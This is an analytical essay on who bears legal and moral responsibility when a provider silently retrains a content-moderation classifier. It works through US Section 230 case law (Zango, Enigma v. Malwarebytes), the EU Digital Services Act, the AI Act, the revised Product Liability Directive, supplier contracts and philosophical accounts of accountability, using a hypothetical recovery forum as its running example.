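None of the court opinions decides who was right about the motive, because they all concern motions to dismiss. On such a motion, the court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

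### Section 230(c)(2)(B) and Zango v. Kaspersky

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects blocking in two ways. Section 230(c)(2)(A) protects a provider or user of an online service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Section 230(c)(2)(B), which does not contain the words "good faith", protects "any action taken to enable or make available" to others the technical means of restricting such material. In the recovery forum's case, (A) would cover the volunteers when they block a post, and (B) would cover the company that supplies their classifier.

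Congress was partly reacting to a 1995 New York court decision about Prodigy, an online service. The court had held that Prodigy, by choosing to filter its message boards, became responsible for offensive material it failed to remove. A service that filtered nothing was legally safer, so companies had a reason not to build filters.

In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit considered whether (B) protects makers of security software. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed a program that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's software classified that program as adware and blocked it. Zango alleged that the block remained even when a user clicked "Allow".

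The court ruled for Kaspersky. Kaspersky supplied content-filtering software, which the statute covers. The statute also requires a protected service to give multiple users access to a computer server, and Kaspersky did this through its update servers, from which customers' software fetched new malware definitions. Zango objected that almost any program can be updated online, but the court answered that a word processor or video game would still not qualify because it doesn't filter objectionable material.

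It made no difference whether users could override the block, because they had chosen to install Kaspersky's software and could buy a less restrictive product if they were unhappy with it. Zango also argued that (B) should protect only filtering done in good faith, but it raised this too late for the court to consider.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about covert blocking. Users can switch to another filter only if they know theirs is blocking things they want. He suggested that without a good-faith limit, or a requirement that blocking be consistent with the user's choice, a filter maker could claim the immunity even when it blocked competitors or blocked "merely at its malicious whim".

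His concern applies well to a silent classifier update. Zango learned of the blocking from customers' complaints, but when a classifier newly blocks a post about a relapse, the volunteers may assume that the post broke their rule and so have no reason to look for another provider.

### The exception for anticompetitive blocking

The trial court dismissed Enigma's lawsuit in 2017, reading *Zango* to mean that Malwarebytes could block whatever it considered objectionable. Federal district courts had also relied on *Zango* in at least two other rulings that dismissed similar suits against Malwarebytes. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal of Enigma's lawsuit by two votes to one. It held that "otherwise objectionable" does not include software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons.

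The majority relied mainly on the purposes listed in section 230, which include preserving competition and giving users more control over what they see. It reasoned that people who choose a security program have to trust the provider to block material "consistent with that user's desires", and would not expect it to block useful software to hurt a rival. The majority still read "objectionable" broadly. It refused to limit the word to material resembling the sexual, violent and harassing content named in the statute, as Enigma wanted, because Congress had probably meant to cover unwanted content that it could not foresee in the 1990s.

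Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the statute contains no exception for competitors. In her view, the majority's real complaint was that Congress had written the law too broadly, which judges have no authority to correct. Her textual argument is strong, since the majority took its exception from the statute's stated goals, and a court could use the same method to find other exceptions.

The majority narrowed its ruling in an amended opinion, which removed an earlier statement that blocking could not depend on who had supplied the content (Tushnet, 2020, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*). That statement would have caused trouble for ordinary filters, which often block a message because it comes from a known spammer.

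Malwarebytes asked the Supreme Court whether judges could create an implied exception of this kind. The Court declined to hear the case, so the 2019 ruling stood.

Law professor Eric Goldman, who had helped file a brief on the case for a group of cybersecurity law professors, criticised the ruling's effect on honest filter makers. *Ninth Circuit Doubles Down on Bad Ruling That Undermines Cybersecurity* (Goldman, 2020) predicted that Malwarebytes would probably show that it had no anticompetitive motive. The company would then have paid to litigate for an immunity it deserved from the start. This is a good objection, because an immunity is valuable largely because it ends cases early, and a competitor can allege a bad motive long before anyone has to prove it.

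### "Malicious", "threat" and "potentially unwanted"

Even after Malwarebytes lost the immunity, Enigma needed a valid claim to hold it liable. Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute on trademarks and unfair competition. Such a claim requires a false statement of fact in commercial advertising that is likely to influence buyers and injure the plaintiff.

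In 2021, the trial court dismissed the case again, this time because it regarded Malwarebytes' labels as opinions. Malwarebytes welcomed the ruling and quoted the court's observation that, because the company had disclosed its criteria, users knew why it might call a program potentially unwanted.

The Ninth Circuit partly reversed this decision in 2023, again by two votes to one. It held that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a statement of fact. But it found that when a security company calls a program "malicious" or a "threat", a reasonable person could take this to mean that the program is malware, which can be tested. The court compared these labels with an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's five-star ratings were opinions because its publisher had to decide which criteria counted, but its medal was factual because a product either met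 two specified manufacturing and labelling standards or did not.

Bumatay answered that software falls on a spectrum, with no verifiable point at which it becomes a threat. He noted that a glossary from the US standards agency NIST has at least 20 definitions of "threat". He warned that security companies would now face lawsuits whenever a court disagreed with how they classified a program.

The ruling revived most of the case, including a New York claim for interference with business relations. A related claim for interference with contracts failed because Enigma's customers had cancelled their subscriptions, which is not a breach of contract.

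On June 6, 2024, the trial court in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) a third time. Malwarebytes argued that a label inside a product is not advertising. Goldman's *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* reports that the court called this a close question but sided with Enigma, partly because the labels appeared during a free trial, beside an "Upgrade Now" button. Goldman objects that the same label would then be advertising before a purchase and something else afterwards.

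Malwarebytes also repeated its argument that the labels could not have deceived anyone because it had disclosed its definitions and criteria. The court disagreed, because Enigma alleged that hundreds of its users had complained after seeing the labels (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*). A published definition may therefore not protect a provider if people reasonably take its label to mean something else.

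The court ordered Malwarebytes to file its answer to the complaint by June 20, 2024. By then, the case had lasted more than seven years without requiring Malwarebytes to prove why it changed its criteria or Enigma to prove that the labels were false. It is unclear whether the case has since settled or reached a judgment.

### A classifier retrained in good faith

US courts do not appear to have decided how section 230(c)(2)(B) applies when a provider retrains a machine-learning classifier. The Enigma case is an imperfect guide because Malwarebytes and Enigma were competitors, Malwarebytes rewrote its criteria deliberately, and its users had not written a policy of their own. A provider that retrains a classifier to catch more Finnish-language threats may never have heard of the recovery forum, whose volunteers wrote their own rule.

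A hosted classifier fits the statute's definitions at least as well as Kaspersky's software did. It filters content, and many deployers reach it through the provider's servers. That connection lets the provider change the classifier overnight, and it also helps the provider qualify for immunity. Open weights are a harder case, because the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Zango* that updates sent on a CD would not be covered. Deployers usually download weights from a server, which might be enough to qualify, but the provider cannot silently update their copies anyway.

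If a good-faith update causes wrongful blocks, the people affected would have very different chances in court.

| Who sues the provider | Possible ground | Difficulty apart from immunity | Would section 230(c)(2)(B) apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member whose post the forum blocks | No obvious one, as she has no contract with the provider | Showing a legal duty and a loss | Probably |
| A business whose messages deployers block | Interference with business relations | Showing that the provider interfered intentionally | Probably |
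| A competitor of the provider | False advertising or interference | Showing a false statement of fact in advertising, or intentional interference | Yes without an anticompetitive motive, but alleging one may keep the case alive |
| The deployer | A broken promise about notice or versions | The provider's terms of service | Untested |

The business's claim would probably fail even without the immunity. Under the New York rule applied to Enigma, the provider must have known about the business relationship, interfered with it intentionally, and either acted solely out of malice or used dishonest, unfair or improper means. An accidental side effect of retraining involves no intent to interfere, malice or improper means.

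A competitor has a better chance. Suppose a company sells both a safety classifier and a customer service chatbot, and after an update the classifier starts to label a rival chatbot's messages as phishing. That label is fairly specific and checkable, so it resembles "malicious" more than "potentially unwanted". "Toxic" would be harder to prove false. Still, the classifier normally returns its label to the deployer's software, which is very different from showing a user a warning beside an "Upgrade Now" button. If the rival alleged that the company had trained the classifier to hurt it, the company's best evidence of good faith would be dated records of the new training data and the reason for adding it. A court might not consider those records until after a motion to dismiss.

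It is also debatable whether anyone "considers" a wrongly blocked post objectionable, as the statute requires. Malwarebytes chose its criteria and defended flagging Enigma's products under them, but nobody at the forum's provider has read the post about the relapse, and the volunteers' rule may allow it. A lawyer could argue that the immunity doesn't cover material that neither the provider nor the user objects to. The likely reply is that (B) protects the supply of a filtering tool, and every filter makes mistakes. If a single mistake removed the protection, providers would have little reason to build filters, which was the problem Congress set out to solve.

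The deployer's own claim is the most uncertain. The volunteers would be suing the company that supplied their filter, whereas Zango and Enigma sued because a filter had blocked their products. If the provider had promised in a contract never to change a version, the volunteers could argue that they were suing over the broken promise, not the blocking. The provider would respond that (B) protects "any action" taken to supply the tool. *Zango* partly supports the provider, since the court told unhappy users to switch products, but the case did not involve a promise to keep the filter unchanged. Most deployers could not make the contract argument, because providers such as OpenAI warn them that the model will change.

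The written policy could help the volunteers if a court adopted Fisher's idea that blocking must be consistent with the user's choice. Malwarebytes' users had left the choice of criteria to the company, so a judge could only guess at what they wanted. With the forum's rule, the judge could compare the blocked posts with a written text. But the Ninth Circuit's 2019 exception covers only anticompetitive motives, and Rawlinson's objection to adding conditions that Congress did not write would apply here too.

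An update can also let harmful posts through, and someone hurt by one might sue the provider for weakening the filter. Neither *Zango* nor the Enigma rulings address such a claim. Congress rejected the reasoning in the Prodigy decision, so the forum should not become liable merely because it filters imperfectly. It is less clear whether (B) gives the classifier's provider the same protection, because the complaint would be that its tool restricted too little. European product liability rules, by contrast, expressly cover software updates.

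## European law on classifier changes and the platforms that rely on them

European Union law gives filter makers no broad immunity like the one Malwarebytes claimed in the United States. But most EU content moderation rules bind the platform that removes a post rather than the company that supplied the classifier.

Suppose a European social network with 200 employees bans encouragement of self-harm but lets members write about their own recovery. The company that supplies its classifier retrains it overnight, and the next morning the network's software removes a member's post about their relapse. The post is lawful, a similar one stayed up last week, and the network has not changed its rules or its threshold for removal.

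### The Digital Services Act: terms and enforcement

The final text of the Digital Services Act (DSA; Council of the European Union, 2022) regulates "providers", meaning services that transmit or store content for their users. Here, the provider is the network. The company that trained the classifier probably owes the member nothing under the DSA, since it stores nothing at her request and did not remove her post.

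Article 14 requires the network to explain in its terms and conditions what it restricts and how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. It must also tell users about "any significant change to the terms and conditions".

A classifier update probably does not count as such a change. The DSA defines terms and conditions as the clauses that govern the contract between a service and its users, and here none of those clauses has changed. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) gives the example of a service that modifies its rules on permitted content, then adds "other such changes which could directly impact" people's ability to use the service. "Such" refers back to changes in the terms, so the network probably has nothing to announce. This is an inference from the wording. The member's lawyer could argue that a classifier that starts removing relapse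 posts directly affects the member's ability to use the service, and a court could take this broader view.

An update can still trigger the duty indirectly. Suppose the terms promise that a person reads every flagged post before the network removes it, and the network drops this step because the new classifier seems accurate enough. The terms are now false, so the network has to correct them, and the correction is probably significant enough to announce. If the terms mentioned only "automated tools", the network could replace its classifier without making them false. A network with vague terms therefore has fewer changes to announce, although the DSA requires clear and unambiguous language.

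The member has a stronger argument under Article 14(4), which covers enforcement as well as wording. The network must apply its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that Article 14 could in principle bring fundamental rights into disputes between users and private platforms, if it is applied in line with European and international human rights standards.

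Diligence presumably includes some checking of the classifier. If a provider has warned that scores may need recalibration and the network has never tested whether they do, the member can reasonably argue that the network was not diligent. It is unclear how much testing would be enough. A company with 200 employees could hardly call it disproportionate to send a few hundred stored posts to the classifier every day, since this costs so little. It would be harder to demand that a small forum replay 30,000 posts after every suspected update.

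### Reasons, complaints and error rates

Article 17 gives the member a right to a "clear and specific" statement of reasons no later than the date the restriction takes effect. The network must tell her what it did to the post, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which term it believes she broke and why, and how she can challenge the decision. This duty applies "regardless of why or how" the network imposed the restriction, so a classifier update doesn't excuse it from giving a statement. The network doesn't have to give one if it doesn't know the user's electronic contact details or if the post is deceptive bulk advertising.

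The network could probably comply without mentioning the update. It would say that its software had detected encouragement of self-harm, cite the rule and explain how the post broke it. Article 17 does not expressly require it to give the model's name or version, or to compare the decision with last week's. The member could point out that the statement must be as precise as reasonably possible and must let her contest the decision effectively. She could add that knowing about the update would help her do that, but the network may not know about it either.

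The explanation is the harder part. The network can't explain why a post violates a particular rule just by citing a score of 0.82 in a category for self-harm instructions. It could adapt the written reasoning of a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, but if it pasted that reasoning into the statement without reading it, it could cite an exception or prohibition that its rules don't contain.

Under Article 20, the member has at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the network may not make it solely by automated means. If she shows that her post is lawful and compatible with the terms, the network must reverse the removal without undue delay. This is the best protection she has under the laws discussed here, because the reviewer has to judge the post against the unchanged rule and can't rely on the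 new classifier's score alone.

A successful complaint restores one post. If the update removed 400 others for the same reason, Article 20 does not expressly require the network to look for them, although the duty of diligence might require it to do so once it has noticed the pattern. Members who dislike complaining, or who assume they broke a rule, would not get their posts back.

The member can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision binds neither side, or go to court. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation from the network for losses caused by its breaches of the DSA. An honest classification error might not be a breach if the network gave reasons and handled the complaint properly.

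These duties are much less effective when an update makes the classifier more lenient. If the network stops removing messages that encourage self-harm, it imposes no restriction and so has no statement of reasons to send. Anyone who reports one of these messages as illegal is entitled to a decision and can complain about that decision, but these rights apply only after someone has seen the message and reported it.

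Article 15 requires the network to publish a report on its moderation at least once a year. The report must describe the network's automated tools and their purposes, and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It must also include how many complaints the network received and how many decisions it reversed.

An annual error rate can hide the effect of an update. Suppose 4% of the network's automated removals were wrong from January to June and 12% were wrong after an update on July 1, with the same number of removals in each half. The network would report 8% for the year. A reader who compared this with the previous year's 4% would see that the error rate had risen, but not when or why. The network could publish monthly figures and mark known updates on them, but Article 15 does not specifically require this.

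The network has to report how accurate the tool is when used on its own platform, so it cannot simply copy the provider's figures. It will probably have to label a sample of its own posts, and the DSA does not oblige the provider to help.

Small and micro enterprises are exempt from Articles 15 and 20 unless they run a very large platform. In EU law a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, so the volunteers' recovery forum would presumably be exempt. It would still have to follow Articles 14 and 17. A member could therefore demand reasons for a removal but would have no right under the DSA to an internal appeal.

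### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates both the companies that supply AI systems and those that use them. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that the law is meant to prevent harm and imposes heavier obligations on riskier systems. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. The network is therefore the deployer under the AI Act, although it is the provider under the DSA.

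The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as machinery, and others have a listed purpose in areas such as education, employment, access to essential services, policing and migration. Ordinary moderation of posts on a social network is not listed, so the network's classifier is probably not high-risk, even though its mistakes can seriously affect a person in crisis.

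Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. An ordinary moderation classifier never needed this assessment, so retraining the network's classifier could change thousands of decisions without being a substantial modification.

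A deployer can turn an ordinary classifier into a high-risk system by changing its purpose. Suppose an employer takes a classifier sold for moderating public forums and uses it to evaluate employees' behaviour from their chat messages. Monitoring and evaluating workers is on the list of high-risk uses, so under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider generally has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out converting its system to a high-risk use.

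Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply tools or components for it, specifying the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Article does not mention notice of retraining, but the agreement should arguably include it, because an employer that cannot find out when its classifier changes will struggle to show that its system remains accurate. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

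The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even once the duties apply, they would not help the social network.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. A company that offers such a model must write documentation for those who intend to build on it, and keep that documentation up to date. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. It must also include the intended tasks, the release date, the input and output formats, the technical requirements for integration and information about the training data.

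This would help the network if it had built its own moderation system by writing a policy for a general-purpose language model, because it could expect the documentation to describe the current model. But a provider could update the documentation on the day it replaced the model, or shortly afterwards, and still appear to satisfy the wording. The documentation also does not have to include flip rates or a comparison of the old and new models on moderation tasks.

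Classifiers sold only for moderation probably fall outside Article 53. OpenAI built omni-moderation on GPT-4o, which is a general-purpose model, but omni-moderation itself is hard to describe as general-purpose because it returns scores for a fixed set of harms. The documentation duty for GPT-4o benefits companies that build on it, which here means OpenAI itself. Providers of open-weight models are largely exempt if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence and the model does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. That exemption may well cover gpt-oss-safeguard, if that model counts as general-purpose at all.

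Article 53 has applied since August 2, 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

Neither the DSA nor the AI Act requires a classifier's provider to compensate people for an ordinary mistake. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. According to Micallef Grimaud, liability for AI remains largely a matter for national law, some of which implements EU directives. The most important of these for software is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products.

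The Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to the recitals, software is a product whether a company installs it on a device or supplies it as an online service, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A hosted classifier therefore appears to be covered, and a free one can be too if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that publishes open weights to promote its business might not qualify.

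The rules on updates fit hosted classifiers closely, because a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates to it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect arose after they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider that retrained a classifier in 2028 therefore could not escape liability by proving that the 2027 version had worked.

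#### A removed post and a missed message

The member whose relapse post disappeared would still have little chance of compensation. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* summarises the damage that counts, which includes death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive's recitals add that "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" do not trigger liability by themselves. The list does not include frustration at losing a post or the advertising income a popular member loses while her posts are down.

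There are two possible exceptions. If the network's software permanently deleted the only copy of something she had written, she could argue that the update destroyed her data. But people who can retrieve their data at no cost have suffered no material loss on this account, and platforms often keep removed posts at least until the appeal deadline has passed. She might also have a claim if losing contact with the community caused a medically certified deterioration in her mental health, though she would have to separate the effect of the removal from the effects of everything else happening in her life.

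The Directive fits the opposite error much better. Suppose someone sends the member a message urging her to try a particular method of self-harm. The old classifier would have held the message for a moderator, but the updated one lets it through, and she follows the advice and is physically injured. The Directive clearly covers personal injury. Under its recitals, when the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so counts in deciding whether it was defective. A classifier sold for detecting self-harm content resembles a smoke alarm in this respect, though one sold mainly to keep conversations polite resembles it less.

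A single missed message would probably not prove a defect, because the test is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and few people expect a classifier to catch everything. Suppose the old classifier missed 100 of every 1,000 dangerous messages and the new one misses 70, but 20 of those 70 are messages the old one would have caught, including the one sent to this member. The provider would emphasise the fall from 100 to 70, and her lawyers would answer that a replay test before release would have revealed those 20 new misses.

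The same test could also weaken the provider's "state of the art" defence, which Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes as applying when scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. That defence is unlikely to cover an error that the provider could have found by running old messages through both classifiers. Warning customers would not necessarily help the provider either, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

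She would also have to prove causation. Even if the old classifier had held the message, a moderator might have released it, or she might have found the same advice elsewhere. Eversheds Sutherland explains that courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, although the defendant can rebut the presumption.

It is less obvious which company she should sue. The Directive does not apply to services as such, and a social network might argue that it provides a service, not a product. The classifier's provider would find this argument harder to make because the Directive expressly includes software supplied as a service. If the network's app is a product, the classifier could be one of its components. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the manufacturers of the product and the component are both liable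 if a defective component was integrated under the product manufacturer's control and made the product defective.

#### Start date and national laws

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, and EU member states have until that day to write them into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, but its coverage of software is much less certain.

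This creates a problem for classifiers that change continuously. OpenAI released omni-moderation in 2024, so a version retrained in 2027 might count as an old product or a new one. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* suggests that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the Directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. A provider that had planned to retrain could argue that it foresaw the change. If courts accepted that argument, people hurt by routine updates to older classifiers could have to rely on the weaker rules.

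Many governments were late in passing the necessary laws. In a November 3, 2026 article, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 member states had started, and the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany had in fact published its new act in the official gazette on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

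A directive generally cannot impose obligations on a private company until a country has adopted it into national law. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but the injured member could still have a weaker claim in a country that missed the deadline than in Germany, even if the same classifier had failed to detect the same message.

Germany has also made it easier for claimants to find out what changed. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a German court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which the defendant may have to compile from existing information. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A&O Shearman reports that the German parliament extended disclosure to companies outside the lawsuit, including software and service providers. A member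 who sued only the social network could ask the court to order the classifier's provider to produce its release dates and test results. The provider could refuse by invoking its right not to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption against the network.

Disclosure helps only if the records still exist. A claimant has three years to sue after learning the relevant facts, and normally no more than ten years after the product reached the market. A provider that deleted an old classifier and its test results after six months could struggle to show that the update had made people safer.

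### Contracts between provider and network

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive. If the network loses members, advertising income or weeks of moderators' time because of the update, it has to rely mainly on its contract with the provider.

OpenAI warns customers that it will make upgrades and that these may disrupt their thresholds, while Moonbounce promises the tested behaviour to customers who keep requesting the same version. Both statements come from product documentation, so their legal force depends on whether the contract incorporates them.

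Software contracts often include a warranty that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes. This warranty would protect Moonbounce's customers from classifier changes more than OpenAI's. If OpenAI upgraded its classifier and the network's scores shifted, the service would still match the documentation, because OpenAI predicted such a shift there. Moonbounce's service would contradict its guide if the company changed the model behind a version and the label started to catch different posts. Moonbounce's customers could lose this advantage if their contract supplied the service "as is" or excluded statements made outside the contract.

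Even a clear breach may bring a customer little compensation, because software companies often limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over some period, such as the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, a network that paid €500 a month could recover at most €6,000, however many members it lost. A network using a free service, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, would recover nothing. National law may override some limits, for example where a company caused the loss deliberately.

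A provider cannot use these clauses against the injured member. The Directive prohibits contract terms that exclude or limit the provider's liability to an injured person, and she never signed the contract. The network also cannot use them to avoid its duties under the DSA. It still has to send a statement of reasons if the provider refuses to explain a decision.

The best time for the network to negotiate for notice is therefore before it signs. Matheson advise makers of medical products to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act on a problem, and to put this in their supplier contracts. The same advice suits a network that relies on someone else's classifier. A large customer can probably negotiate such terms, but the volunteers at the recovery forum will usually have to accept the standard ones or choose another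 provider.

### Who owes what to whom

The last column of the table is an inference from the wording of each law, because none of the provisions mentions updates to a moderation classifier.

| Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | Notice of a classifier update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Its users | Terms that describe its moderation, and notice of significant changes to them (DSA, Article 14) | Only if the terms change too |
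| Network, unless small | The public | An annual report with accuracy and error indicators (DSA, Article 15) | No |
| Network | A user whose post it removes | Reasons for the removal (DSA, Article 17) | Probably not |
| Network, unless small | A user who complains | A review that is not solely automated (DSA, Article 20) | No |
| Supplier of a component | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Information and assistance set out in a written agreement (AI Act, Article 25) | Arguably, from December 2027 at the earliest |
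| Provider of a general-purpose model | Companies that build on it | Up-to-date documentation (AI Act, Article 53) | New documentation, but no advance notice |
| Manufacturer of a defective classifier | An injured person | Compensation for the listed kinds of damage (Product Liability Directive) | No |
| Classifier's provider | Network | Whatever the contract promises | Only if the contract requires it |
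| Nobody, under these three laws | Network using an ordinary moderation classifier | Advance notice that the provider will retrain it | No |
| Nobody, under these three laws | User whose post the new classifier treats differently | Notice that enforcement changed while the terms stayed the same | No |

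## Arguments over who should answer for a changed decision

Because the law rarely requires notice of a classifier update, who should answer for the results is largely a moral question. Suppose that after an unannounced update, the recovery forum's software holds back a post about a relapse that it would have published the day before, and the member who wrote it asks why.

Answering for the changed decision could mean explaining it, correcting it, compensating the member or accepting blame, and different parties could owe her different things. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as an arrangement in which one party gives an account of its conduct to another, which judges the account and may impose consequences. The member can ask the volunteers for an account, but they can't give a full one without the provider's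 help, and the provider may have no obligation to them.

### Control, knowledge and many hands

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an action only if the person had enough control over it (the control condition) and knew enough about it (the epistemic condition), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). On one standard account, having control means that the person could have done otherwise. The volunteers' software caused the delay to the relapse post, but causing the delay is not enough to make the volunteers blameworthy.

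In this case neither party fully meets both conditions. The provider knew it had retrained the classifier and could have postponed the update, but it did not know about the forum's rule or its 0.80 threshold. The volunteers knew the rule and the threshold and could have released the post, but they did not know the classifier had changed.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty among public officials and called it the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where teams build software partly from components that other organisations made. She described three further barriers to accountability: bugs, blaming the computer, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. *Accountability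 in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four barriers for machine learning.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that hosted AI services make the problem harder because the people involved now work for separate companies. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on what each company can see, which is only a step or two along the supply chain. A provider may not know what its customers use a model for, and customers rarely know how the provider trained it. Providers update their models regularly, and customers may be unable to see the change or reassess the model. Providers also reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through it, much as software vendors did when Nissenbaum was writing.

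### The deployer chose the tool

The forum should answer to the member first and take the matter up with its supplier afterwards, as a restaurant does when it serves bad fish. The forum chose to use a classifier and decided that a score of 0.80 should hold a post. The member has dealt only with the forum, only its volunteers can release her post, and they know best what their rule is for. If they could blame a supplier, every business would have a reason to outsource its hardest decisions and to learn as little as possible about how the supplier makes them.

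European data protection law often starts from a similar position. Cobbe and colleagues explain that the customer of an AI service is probably the "controller", with primary responsibility for the personal data involved, while the provider may only be a "processor" acting on the customer's instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) supports the practical side of the argument, though it does not settle who is to blame. It proposes that deployers keep tests for each type of risk in their application and start a formal review when a provider's update breaks a limit they have set.

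The volunteers would reply that they didn't know about the update. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* asks whether people are to blame only if they are aware of what makes an action wrong, or whether being able to be aware is enough. If being able is enough, the volunteers have a weak excuse, since a daily check on a few hundred stored posts would probably have revealed the change. But it seems harsh to blame three volunteers for not running a check they had never heard of. A social network with a team of engineers has much less excuse.

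Putting all the blame on the deployer also lets the provider off too easily. According to AIhub, the researcher Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position in a system that absorbs the blame when automation fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A volunteer who apologises for a change she did not make and cannot explain is in that position, and her apology gives the provider no reason to warn anyone next time. Choosing the tool gives the deployer good reason to explain and correct its decisions, but does little to justify blaming it for every change in the tool.

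### The provider made the change

The provider chose the training data, the release date and whether to announce the update. Before release, it could also have counted how many decisions the update would change, with far less work than deployers would need. If 5,000 deployers each spent four hours testing an update, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, largely repeating one another's work. The provider could run one comparison and send everyone the results.

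A Jotwell review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper mentions that the many hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict or enterprise liability for algorithmic systems. Strict liability, like the EU's product liability rules, does not depend on carelessness, so the injured person does not have to prove which of the many parties was at fault. If providers had to pay for the effects of their updates, they would have a strong reason to test the updates and announce them.

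Cobbe and colleagues come close to arguing that the provider alone should answer when they warn that rules aimed at companies further down the chain can shield those who control production. But they insist that responsibility is distributed, so this position is a reconstruction that goes further than their argument.

Its main weakness is that a provider can know about a change without knowing its effects. Suppose an update lowers the score of the same text from 0.82 to 0.74 for every customer. The decision changes only at the recovery forum, which has a threshold of 0.80 and now publishes the text. A social network with a threshold of 0.60 still blocks it, and a news site with a threshold of 0.90 still publishes it.

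If the provider had to answer for that decision, it would reasonably want to know every deployer's threshold and policy, and perhaps to approve them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that "know your customer" checks, common in finance, could help providers understand what their customers are doing. Such a check could lead a cautious provider to refuse to serve a forum where people discuss self-harm.

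### Responsibility that moves with notice

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", without reducing the responsibility of the regulated organisation that uses the system. This suggests how notifying a deployer of a classifier update could shift responsibility for the update from the provider towards the deployer, though the proposal is not specifically about safety classifiers.

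After a silent update, the provider should answer for failing to warn the volunteers, but the volunteers should still be responsible to the member for reviewing her post promptly. If the provider had instead written 60 days earlier, named both models and the affected categories, and kept both models running, the volunteers could have tested the new one, moved their threshold or looked for another service. If they ignored the email and an afternoon's test would have revealed the problem, they would bear much of the blame for the delayed post. The provider would still be responsible for anything its notice concealed, such as a known drop in accuracy on posts about eating disorders.

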